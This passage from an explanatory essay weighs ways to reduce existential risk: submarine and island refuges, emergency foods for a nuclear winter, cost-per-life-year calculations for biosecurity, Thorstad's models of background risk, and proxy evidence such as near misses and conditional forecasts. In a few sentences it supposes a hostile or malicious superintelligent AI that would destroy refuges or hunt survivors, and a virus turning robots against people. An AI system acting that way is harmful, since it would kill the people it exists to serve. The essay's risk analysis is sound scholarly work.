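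To estimate the cost, Jebari compares the refuge with an American Ohio-class submarine, which has a nuclear reactor and a crew of 155 and costs about 2 billion dollars. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would cost far less than a settlement on the Moon. Jebari scales up an optimistic estimate for a four-person lunar base and gets 700 billion dollars for 80 people, plus 150 billion a year.

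### Submarines, islands and the Moon

A submarine could also serve as the refuge itself. Turchin and Green, in *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017), point out that nuclear submarines already make their own oxygen and fresh water, can hide, and lose waste heat easily to the sea. Heat is a bigger problem for underground refuges, because rock gets about 25°C hotter with each kilometre of depth. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, in *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (2015), suggest building them near flowing groundwater or in ice to keep them cool, and making food chemically so that residents depend less on the surface.

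The cheapest of Turchin and Green's options would leave submarines in military service but add women to the crews, along with seeds, books and survival equipment. They put the cost at 1 to 100 million dollars. Converting a retired submarine would cost up to about 1 billion. If supplies replaced the 24 missiles on an Ohio-class vessel, it would have room for 1,416 tonnes. At 5 kg per person per day, that would last its crew of 155 for:

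1,416,000 / (155 × 5) ≈ 1,827 days, or 5 years

This calculation covers only storage. The longest a submarine is known to have stayed underwater is about three months, and Turchin and Green think one could last at most about five years without an overhaul in port. They guess that such refuges would give humanity a 1 to 10% chance of survival, depending on the disaster.

Islands can shelter many more people. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* argues that the number and variety of islands make it more likely that one will offer protection, and suggests using an island as a base for a submarine refuge. In a 2020 paper, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson ranked 20 island states with more than 250,000 people and no land borders as refuges from an extreme pandemic. They compared location, population, resources and society across nine areas. Australia came first, closely followed by New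 Zealand and then Iceland, with the other countries well behind.

The ranking left out how quickly a country could close its borders. Covid-19 provided a partial test when Australia and New Zealand closed theirs to most travellers in March 2020. Both had very few deaths that year, but in August an outbreak of unknown origin began in Auckland after more than three months without known local transmission. With a much deadlier disease, one such failure could be disastrous.

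Boyd and Wilson later used 13 factors to compare how well 38 island countries would cope with a disaster that blocks sunlight. Australia and New Zealand again did best, and Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu also looked promising. New Zealand normally exports so much food that it could still feed its people if crop production fell by 61%. But its high rank doesn't mean it is ready. In 2023 Wilson and colleagues calculated that its existing output of frost-resistant crops would fall 71% short of the population's needs in a severe nuclear winter, so it would have to keep its dairy industry running or quickly plant different crops.

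Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger have also planned for what to do in case every refuge fails. In 2018 they proposed burying human DNA and records on the Moon, where another civilisation might find them many millions of years later and try to recreate human beings. This wouldn't save anybody from the catastrophe, but it might preserve something of value.

### How often a refuge would decide the outcome

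Beckstead argues that a refuge would help only if a global catastrophe occurred, people in the refuge survived it, and they then helped civilisation recover when people outside could not do so alone. He reviews the catastrophes that others have proposed and finds few in which all three conditions hold.

- **Too much damage.** A hostile AI system or runaway self-copying machines would probably destroy the refuge as well.
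- **Too little damage.** After an earthquake or hurricane, enough people and skills would remain without a refuge.
- **Lasting damage.** If the environment changes permanently, residents eventually emerge into conditions they can't survive.

That leaves engineered pandemics and cobalt bombs (nuclear weapons designed to spread long-lasting radiation). Beckstead doubts that residents would be the only survivors in either case. A pandemic would have to reach all of the more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples. No one is publicly known to have built a cobalt bomb, and the radioactive material would be unlikely to spread evenly enough to kill everybody.

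Turchin and Green reply that Beckstead underestimates new technology. An attacker might release several engineered diseases at once, and Russia has worked on a nuclear torpedo that could carry cobalt. They use asteroids to illustrate how rarely a disaster would be the right size for a refuge to make a difference. If each tenfold increase in diameter makes an asteroid 30 times rarer, and submarines are decisive only for asteroids around 10 km across, then submarines would matter in about 3% of impacts. Their figures therefore support Beckstead's view that most disasters are too small or too large.

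Beckstead expects unforeseen disasters to follow the same pattern. This inference is weak, because the known list contains only dangers that people have imagined. But Jebari gives no reason to think that unknown disasters would be the right size more often than known ones.

Beckstead thinks refuges are more promising in cases of famine or social collapse, although a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's surviving food and skills. Its advantage would be having people, tools and supplies already together and organised. He suspects that ordinary biosecurity, nuclear security and tests of emergency food production would achieve more than refuges.

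### Food without sunlight or industry

Emergency food could keep billions of people alive. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 5 billion people could starve after a war between the United States and Russia that put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere.

Feeding everyone from stockpiles alone would be expensive. About 600 g of dry rice a day provides 2,100 kilocalories. Supplying 8 billion people for five years would take nearly 9 billion tonnes, roughly three times the world's annual grain harvest. At an assumed 500 dollars a tonne, the rice would cost about 4.4 trillion dollars, not including storage. Researchers have therefore looked for foods that people could start producing after the disaster, before existing stocks run out.

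| Source | Estimated output | Main limit or cost | What people have tried | What is only modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaweed | The equivalent of 45% of human food demand after 9–14 months | Building the farms; too much iodine for people to eat it in large amounts | Large commercial farms | Growth in the oceans of a nuclear winter |
| Protein from bacteria fed on natural gas | 7–11% of protein needs after one year | Building factories quickly | Commercial production of animal feed | Round-the-clock construction worldwide |
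| Leaf concentrate | No firm global figure | Toxins in many leaves | Extraction and chemical tests | Use as a major food for whole populations |
| Crops in simple greenhouses in the tropics | 36% of food needs after one year, and all of them after 30 months | Plastic film; about 2.30 dollars extra per kilogram of dry food | Ordinary greenhouse farming | Yields and construction after the disaster |

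The seaweed estimate comes from Jehn's 2024 study, the protein estimate from Juan García Martínez and colleagues, and the greenhouse estimate from Kyle Alvarado and colleagues. The percentages can't be added together, because the projects would compete for workers and materials. The seaweed figure also includes animal feed and fuel. Moving cold-tolerant crops such as wheat and potatoes towards the equator would need less construction, but farmers would need the right seeds and time to learn how to grow them.

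Leaf concentrate shows how much laboratory work can establish. Workers crush leaves, heat the juice and collect the protein that separates from it. When Joshua Pearce and colleagues tested concentrate from red maple leaves in 2019, they found at least eight toxic chemicals. None seemed a substantial risk unless people ate a great deal of the concentrate, which they might do in a famine.

A failure of industry would rule out some of these foods, because bacterial protein needs factories and gas, and greenhouses need plastic. In a 2024 model by Jessica Moersdorf and colleagues, a worldwide loss of electrical infrastructure eventually cut yields of major crops by 35–48%, as farmers ran out of fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Sunlight would still be normal, so the remedy would instead be more farmland, more manual work and fertiliser from waste. A nuclear war could both reduce sunlight and disable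 industry.

Preparation would cost far less than storing the food. Denkenberger and Pearce estimated in 2016 that planning, research and development for a 10% fall in world food production would cost at most $400 per life saved. Both men have promoted these foods for years, and many of their inputs were guesses with wide margins. A government could start with a cheaper test by paying one animal feed factory to make food for people for a month, then measuring how much it produced, whether the food was safe and how long the switch took.

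### Protection and carelessness

During the Cold War, critics of fallout shelters feared that the shelters would make nuclear war seem acceptable. The same worry applies to refuges and emergency food, because leaders who expect to survive may take more risks. In the model of three defence layers, suppose a new measure makes resilience 20% less likely to fail, but leaders become so careless that prevention fails 25% more often. The risk of extinction then stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1), while a global catastrophe becomes more likely.

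The danger depends on whom the measure protects. A bunker for presidents and generals shelters the people who decide whether to start a war, whereas Jebari's refuge, with its 150 residents chosen by lot, would probably not include them. Emergency food is harder to judge because most of the people it saved would have had no part in that decision, but a state that could feed itself through a nuclear winter would lose one reason not to attack, and nobody has measured either effect.

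### How much of the risk these measures reach

Resilience measures are easier to specify because people need roughly the same food, water and warmth after any disaster. Some hazards, such as soot and asteroids, also can't adapt to a defence. Designers can test most of the parts in advance, by sealing volunteers in a refuge for a year or running a protein factory for a month. Proposals usually lack someone to carry them out. Most of the benefit of a refuge, for example, goes to future generations, so no present government has a strong reason to pay for one.

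A measure that is easy to specify may not address the largest risks. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war and 1 in 10,000 from supervolcanoes. All his separate estimates add up to about 19%. Nuclear war and supervolcanoes, the main reasons to develop food for a darkened world, make up less than 1% of that total. Including engineered pandemics, where refuges might help, raises the share to about 18%.

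More than half of Ord's total estimate of existential risk comes from AI. Turchin and Green think a submarine might outlast a computer virus that turned robots against people, because the robots would eventually run out of power. They expect no refuge to work against a malicious superintelligence, which could search for survivors indefinitely.

Refuges would also remove only part of the risk they reach. If they saved humanity in 10% (the top of Turchin and Green's range) of the cases within that 18%, they would remove about 2% of the total risk. The share would be larger for someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than Ord does. The case for emergency food depends less on these figures, because emergency food could prevent billions of deaths even in a disaster that humanity would survive without it.

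## How can anyone estimate how much a measure reduces existential risk?

The figure of about 2% for refuges depends on a guess about how often they would save humanity. Estimates for other measures also depend on guesses, because nobody can observe how many existential catastrophes a measure has prevented. Doctors can test a vaccine by comparing people who received it with people who did not, but there is only one humanity, and it has never suffered an existential catastrophe.

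Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens doesn't help much. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% a year and a measure halves it. The chance of getting through the next 50 years is 95.1% without the measure and 97.5% with it, so 50 years without a catastrophe would be almost no evidence that the measure worked.

Analysts start from a baseline risk, assume the measure removes some share of it, and compare that reduction with the cost. They usually know the cost better than either the baseline risk or the share removed.

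### A calculation for biosecurity

A widely cited example comes from Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They asked how much it would cost to save one year of life by strengthening health systems around the world. Their formula is:

cost per life-year = C / (N × L × R)

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| *C*, the cost of a century of protection | $250 billion | Extrapolated from a World Bank estimate of $1.9–3.4 billion a year, over five years, to bring all human and animal health systems up to minimum standards |
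| *N*, the expected number of biological extinctions in a century | 0.0000016 to 0.02 | Partly data, partly guesses |
| *L*, the life-years lost in an extinction | 10¹⁶ | Assumes 10 billion people for about 1.6 million years, roughly as long as *Homo erectus* lasted |
| *R*, the share of the risk removed | 1% | Assumption |

The World Bank also estimated that better health systems would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. Millett and Snyder-Beattie used 20% for ordinary attacks but only 1% for extinction, because anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design the disease to defeat medical defences. That is a sensible reason to choose a number below 20%, but it doesn't show that the number should be 1%.

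They estimated *N* in three ways. One was an informal survey at a 2008 conference, where the median participant put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2% for an engineered pandemic and 0.05% for a natural one.

Another method starts from a risk assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which estimated a 0.002% to 0.1% annual chance that an accident in American research on enhanced pathogens would cause a global pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this range to account for deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8%. They then assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in existential catastrophe, a figure they call somewhat arbitrary.

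The last method used a power law, like Hanson's calculation for refuges. If the chance that an attack kills more than *x* people is *x*^(−0.5), the chance that it kills more than 5 billion is about 0.000014. If there is one attack a year and a tenth of attacks that deadly lead to extinction, the risk of extinction is about 1.4 in a million per year. The exponent comes from real attacks, none of which killed close to 5 billion people.

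With the survey's higher figure, the formula gives:

$250 billion / (0.02 × 10¹⁶ × 0.01) = $0.125 per life-year

The table shows how the answer changes if the assumed effect is ten times smaller or larger.

| Source of the baseline | Effect of 0.1% | Effect of 1% (original) | Effect of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | $1.25–50 | $0.13–5 | $0.01–0.50 |
| Laboratory accidents | $310–16,000 | $31–1,600 | $3–160 |
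| Power law | $180–500 | $18–50 | $1.80–5 |

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on how else the money could be spent. Used against ordinary biological disasters, which kill tens of thousands of people each, the same $250 billion would save life-years at a cost of at least $250,000 each. Preventing extinction costs less than that per life-year in every cell of the table. But Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, estimates that the best global health charities save a life-year for about $100. The power-law estimate is below $100 if the effect is 1%, but not if it is 0.1%.

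Millett and Snyder-Beattie present their results as order-of-magnitude comparisons and recommend more research before anyone spends large sums. The formula also helps with cheaper measures. The office that supports the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year. Giving it an extra $10 million a year would cost $1 billion over a century, 1/250 of the price of the health programme. This would be as cost-effective as the health programme if it removed only 0.004% of the risk. Nobody knows whether it would, but people may find it easier to judge whether an effect exceeds a very low threshold than to estimate its size.

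Most of the advantage over ordinary disasters comes from the large value of *L*. When Millett and Snyder-Beattie discounted future benefits by 5% a year, which nearly removes the far future from the calculation, the survey estimate rose to between $1,300 and $52,000 per life-year, still below the $100,000 that rich countries often accept for health care. The estimates based on accidents and the power law rose above that threshold, to at least $190,000. Most of the dispute about such calculations is therefore about how to count people who don't exist yet.

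### Counting only people alive today

One way to avoid the dispute over future generations is to leave them out of the calculation. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the US government should spend much more on preventing catastrophe even if future generations don't matter. They use the cost-benefit analysis that American agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

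1. **Baseline.** They take Ord's estimates for the next century of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade at a constant rate. The average American would then have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.
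2. **Measures and cost.** The programme includes protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, taking nuclear missiles off high alert, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over the decade.
3. **Effect.** They assume that it would lower the risk for the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.
4. **Lives.** A catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of a world population of 9 billion. For 330 million Americans, a cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 lives on average.
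5. **Value.** The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $7 million or more. (This figure comes from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death.) The lives are then worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after ten years of discounting at 7%.

The benefit is more than 1.5 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans already alive. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, including a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

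The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weakest step in the argument. To defend it, they ask readers to imagine many worlds that match the available evidence about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to understand but adds no evidence for it. The conservative version of the argument breaks even at about 0.06 points. If the true effect were 0.01 points, the benefit would be about $65 billion and the programme would fail the cost-benefit test, even with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%.

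The reduction also can't be larger than the baseline risk. The sceptics in the forecasting project on AI put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI at 0.12% for the whole century, so anyone with a similarly low estimate would expect the AI part of the programme to reduce existential risk very little.

Shulman and Thornley make a stronger argument for the pandemic measures, because its baseline risk comes from past events rather than forecasts of something unprecedented. Pandemics as bad as Covid-19 have occurred about once a century, which suggests a risk of 1% a year. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Lowering the annual risk by 0.2 percentage points, a fifth of the baseline, would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures would cost. The size of that reduction is still an assumption.

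Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, applies the same kind of valuation to AI. At about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Spread over 20 years, that could justify spending around 5% of national income each year. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1% a year is worthwhile even without counting future generations. He compares this with Covid-19, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of its national income to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. But the $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so spending that removed only a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 per person.

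Shulman and Thornley also have a political reason for leaving out future generations. If preventing the loss of all future people mattered more than everything else, governments should cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would remove any government that tried. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, people pay roughly what their own safety is worth to them. That may not justify building refuges, which do little for the present generation, so Shulman and Thornley suggest that governments build them only when voters are willing to pay for the benefit to later generations.

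### Thorstad's simple model

Other philosophers do count future generations, but allow for the chance that those generations never live. *High risk, low reward* (Thorstad, 2023) examines a model that *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad, 2022) credits to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In this model, every century that humanity survives has the same value *v*, and each carries the same risk *r* of extinction.

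Let *V* be the expected value of the future. With probability 1 − *r*, humanity survives this century, gains *v* and then faces the same prospects again:

V = (1 − r)(v + V)

Solving for *V* gives:

V = v(1 − r) / r

Surviving this century is therefore worth *v* + *V*, which equals *v*/*r*. A measure that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, raises the chance of survival by *fr*. Its value is:

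fr × v/r = fv

The gain from halving the risk is the same whatever *r* is, because *r* cancels out. If *r* is 20%, halving it adds 10 percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival is worth 5*v*, so the gain is 0.5*v*. If *r* is 2%, halving it adds only 1 point, but survival is worth 50*v*, so the gain is again 0.5*v*. When the risk is higher, halving it removes more danger, but the people saved will probably not survive long.

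If a measure instead lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points, it is worth less when the starting risk is higher. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05*v*, while cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5*v*. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with an economic model in which the chance of dying, alone or with everyone else, makes people give less weight to the future.

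Two more favourable assumptions add little to the value of reducing a high risk. The first is that each century is worth more than the last, so that the tenth from now is worth 10*v*. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 50*v* if the risk is constant at 0.2% per century, but only 0.5*v* if it is constant at 20%. The second is that a measure cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century. If the risk starts at 20%, such a measure is worth five-ninths of *v*.

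#### What the model does to the biosecurity figures

Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed that humanity would last more than a million years if no disease destroyed it. Thorstad replaces that assumption with a constant risk of extinction from all causes. With 10 billion people, a century contains 10¹² life-years. At a total risk of 20% per century, survival is worth 5 × 10¹² life-years instead of 10¹⁶, so every estimate of the cost per life-year saved rises by a factor of 2,000.

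| Source of the baseline | Original cost per life-year | With a 20% risk from all causes |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.13–5 | $250–10,000 |
| Laboratory accidents | $31–1,600 | $62,500–3.1 million |
| Power law | $18–50 | $36,000–100,000 |

(Thorstad's upper figure for the survey is $1,000, because his table has 0.005 where Millett and Snyder-Beattie have 0.0005.) None of these costs is below the charity benchmark of $100. Changing the background risk therefore affects the result far more than changing the measure's assumed effect tenfold.

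Falling birth rates could have a similar effect. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which at most 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born, even without a catastrophe. At 80 years each, 30 billion lives come to 2.4 × 10¹² life-years, about 4,000 times fewer than Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed. The projection is uncertain because nobody can predict birth rates over many centuries, but the assumption that the population stays at 10 billion is uncertain for the same reason.

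Thorstad also objects to estimates that don't make clear which period a reduction covers. Bostrom wrote in 2013 that reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. This holds only if the reduction applies to the total risk over the billion years that he assumed humanity could last. To have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, humanity would need an average risk below about 2 in a million per century. Someone who thinks the present risk is 20% per century would have to expect it to fall about 100,000-fold to reach that average.

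Prevention still has value in the simple model, since *v* is a century of life for everybody on Earth. If $250 billion removed 1% of the risk from all causes, it would save 10¹⁰ life-years at $25 each, which beats the charity benchmark. The biosecurity programme does worse because it removes 1% of only a small part of the total risk. Shulman and Thornley's argument is also unaffected, because it doesn't rely on the value of the far future.

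### If the danger passes

The assumption of constant risk is disputable. Many people who think the present risk is high also expect it to fall once humanity learns to manage its new technologies. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this dangerous phase the "time of perils".

If the danger lasts only for this century and the risk then drops to a low level *s*, survival is worth *v*/*s* instead of *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* is then worth:

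f × r × v/s

The present risk no longer cancels out, so removing a given fraction of it is worth more when the risk is higher, as most people would expect. With *s* at 0.1% per century, removing a tenth of the present risk is worth 20*v* if that risk is 20% and 2*v* if it is 2%.

If the danger lasts longer, humanity may not survive to reach the safe period. Thorstad calculates the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% per century until the danger ends. If the risk instead stayed constant, the same action would be worth 0.1*v*.

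| Risk per century after the danger | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 26.9*v* | 0.1*v* |

The reply therefore succeeds only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterward is very low. Thorstad considers three reasons to expect this and doubts all of them.

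- **Wisdom.** Ord hopes that humanity will become more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad finds little explanation of how this would cut the risk so far. If a country with 5% of the world's people began to care about everyone, for example, its concern would cover only 20 times as many people.
- **Wealth.** The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that new technology drives the main risks more than consumption does. The argument also assumes that societies divide their resources in the best way, although countries tend to leave global public goods to others.
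- **Space settlement.** Colonies on other planets would protect humanity from an asteroid. They would do much less against a hostile AI system or an engineered disease that could travel between planets, at least until people live around distant stars.

A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suggests that Aschenbrenner's result depends mainly on whether safety research lowers risk quickly enough, but had not checked this against the mathematics. If the commenter is right, the record of past safety research would be more relevant than forecasts of economic growth.

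Thorstad leaves out the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by helping humanity manage every other risk, because it raises too many questions for one paper. This is a large omission, since people who attribute most of the present risk to AI may expect AI to do this if it turns out to be safe.

Doubts about the three arguments also don't show that a fall in risk is very unlikely. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger lasts two centuries and risk then falls to 0.1%, and a 90% chance that risk stays constant. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth about 1.7*v*, which is 17 times its value if risk were certain to stay constant. Even a 1 in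 160 chance that risk falls this way would double that value.

The reply is therefore relevant even to people who think a safe future is unlikely, but it makes the final figure depend on the most hopeful scenario in the calculation, so two analysts could agree about what a measure does this century and still give estimates of its value that differ by a factor of a hundred.

### Measures that lower one risk and raise another

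An analyst can correctly estimate how much a measure reduces the risk it targets and still be wrong about whether it reduces existential risk overall. Suppose a government speeds up AI research in order to design vaccines faster. Starting from Ord's estimates of 3% for pandemic risk and 10% for AI risk, the programme might cut the pandemic risk by a fifth, to 2.4%, and raise the AI risk by a twentieth, to 10.5%. The total risk would then fall by 0.1 percentage points. If the AI risk rose to 10.7% instead, the programme would do net harm. Because the AI risk is larger, even a small proportional error in estimating it can exceed the whole reduction in pandemic risk, so an analyst who has studied only pandemics can't judge the programme.

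Thorstad notes that leading researchers who worry about existential risk oppose work on asteroid deflection because someone could use it to direct an asteroid at the Earth. The DART test gives no evidence about how governments would use the ability to deflect asteroids.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models a one-year pause in all science. The pause would delay the benefits of research, such as better health, but it would also delay a dangerous period that new discoveries would bring. If that period includes a risk of extinction, whether the pause is worthwhile depends heavily on how much people value the future after the dangerous period. Even if they agreed on every probability, someone who cares mostly about the next few decades could reject the pause, while someone who gives great weight to a long and good future could accept it.

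#### Preventing extinction and prolonging suffering

A more basic objection is that survival itself might be harmful. Shulman and Thornley note that some longtermists care more about preventing future suffering than about ensuring that future generations exist. If humanity survives, it could spread factory farming to other planets or create vast numbers of digital minds that suffer. A measure that prevents only extinction would leave more time for such suffering.

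In the simple model, the value of reducing risk is *fv*, so it is negative if *v* is negative. Suppose there is a 99% chance of a good future worth 1 and a 1% chance of one so full of suffering that it is worth −100. Then *v* is 0.99 − 1, or −0.01. Whether extinction would be a loss therefore depends on how likely the terrible future is and how much happiness would outweigh its suffering, and the second is a moral question that no experiment can answer.

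Human extinction would not necessarily end suffering, however. Wild animals would still starve and fall ill, and another intelligent species might evolve and repeat humanity's mistakes. The objection also applies much more to some measures than to others. A sealed refuge mainly keeps the species alive, whereas better cooperation between states, or AI systems that reliably follow humane values, could make both nuclear war and lasting cruelty less likely. People who disagree about the value of the future therefore have a reason to favour measures that improve it as well as prolong it. They can also agree to protect the billions of people alive now, whose deaths would be terrible whatever happened afterwards.

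### What can stand in for outcome data

Researchers can't observe prevented extinctions, but they can observe some of the steps on the way to one.

#### Near misses

Accidents and false alarms happen often enough to be counted. Suppose laboratories have 40 leaks a year, and one leak in 40,000 starts a global pandemic. Leaks would then cause one pandemic every 1,000 years on average. If a rule halved the number of leaks, the drop from 40 to 20 would be noticeable within a year or two, but the effect on the number of pandemics would take many thousands of years to detect.

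A fall in reported laboratory leaks indicates a lower risk of a pandemic only if the measure prevents the dangerous leaks as well as the minor ones. A rule that prevented needle injuries but not air filter failures might halve the count and leave the main route to a pandemic open. Changes in reporting can also affect the count. Laboratories that fear punishment may report fewer leaks, and a new system that encourages honest reporting may make safety appear to get worse.

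There have been few near misses with nuclear war, and they are hard to interpret. Shulman and Thornley cite Martin Hellman's estimate that the annual chance of a war between the United States and Russia arising from something like the Cuban Missile Crisis is between 0.02% and 0.5%, a 25-fold range. Near misses are more useful for showing which procedure failed, such as the check for false alarms, than for calculating the total risk.

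#### Exercises and component tests

An exercise can measure how often a defence fails against somebody who is trying to defeat it. In the test with disguised orders described earlier, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped the dangerous material, or about 95%. Regulators could repeat the exercise under the new American rules. Suppose the share fell to 19%, a reduction of four-fifths. To estimate the effect on the whole risk, an analyst would need two more figures:

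reduction = share of the risk that passes through suppliers × reduction measured in the exercise × share of blocked attackers who don't succeed another way

If half the risk passes through suppliers, as in the earlier example of DNA checks, but half of the blocked attackers succeed by another route, the checks reduce the risk by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 20%. Only the 0.8 comes from a test. But the calculation shows that investigating other routes would now be more useful than repeating the test, and it gives critics a specific number to dispute.

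Testing single components can also replace some of the guesswork about health systems. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest paying people or companies to avoid influenza for a year while they keep essential services such as power and sanitation running. The experiment would show which precautions work and what they cost, but not whether the same staff would come to work during an outbreak of a disease that killed most of the people it infected. AI developers can combine component tests in a safety case, but someone still has to judge how well the test conditions match a real emergency.

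Governments could learn more by choosing at random which sites adopt a measure first. If inspectors began visiting a randomly chosen half of a country's high-security laboratories this year and the rest in two years, officials could compare leaks in the two groups in the meantime. This would be a controlled trial of whether inspections reduce leaks, but it would not measure their effect on the risk of extinction.

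#### Forecasts that depend on a policy

Forecasters can give one probability of catastrophe if a government adopts a policy and another if it doesn't. The difference between the two can be a badly misleading estimate of the policy's effect, because governments are more likely to act when the danger is obvious.

In an invented example, there is a 20% chance that AI turns out to be very dangerous. The risk of catastrophe is then 20% without a strict law and 10% with one. Otherwise it is 1% without the law and 0.5% with it. The law halves the risk in both cases. But suppose governments would pass it with 80% probability if AI were very dangerous and with 10% probability if it were not. An accurate forecaster would then give these answers:

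| | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| If governments pass the law | 6.8% |
| If they don't | 2.0% |

A reader could easily conclude that the law more than triples the risk. To avoid this, organisers could ask forecasters to imagine that governments decide by lottery whether to pass the law, so that the decision is not evidence about the danger. Forecasters can understand such a question, but nobody can score their answers unless governments hold a real lottery.

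Forecasts about the near future are easier to score. Before the disguised orders go out, forecasters could predict what share of them the suppliers will ship under the new rules. Before a randomized trial of inspections, they could predict the difference in leaks between the inspected and uninspected groups. The results would show whose judgement about these safeguards deserves weight. They might not show who is right about extinction, because forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions in the persuasion tournament had almost no relation to their long-term estimates.
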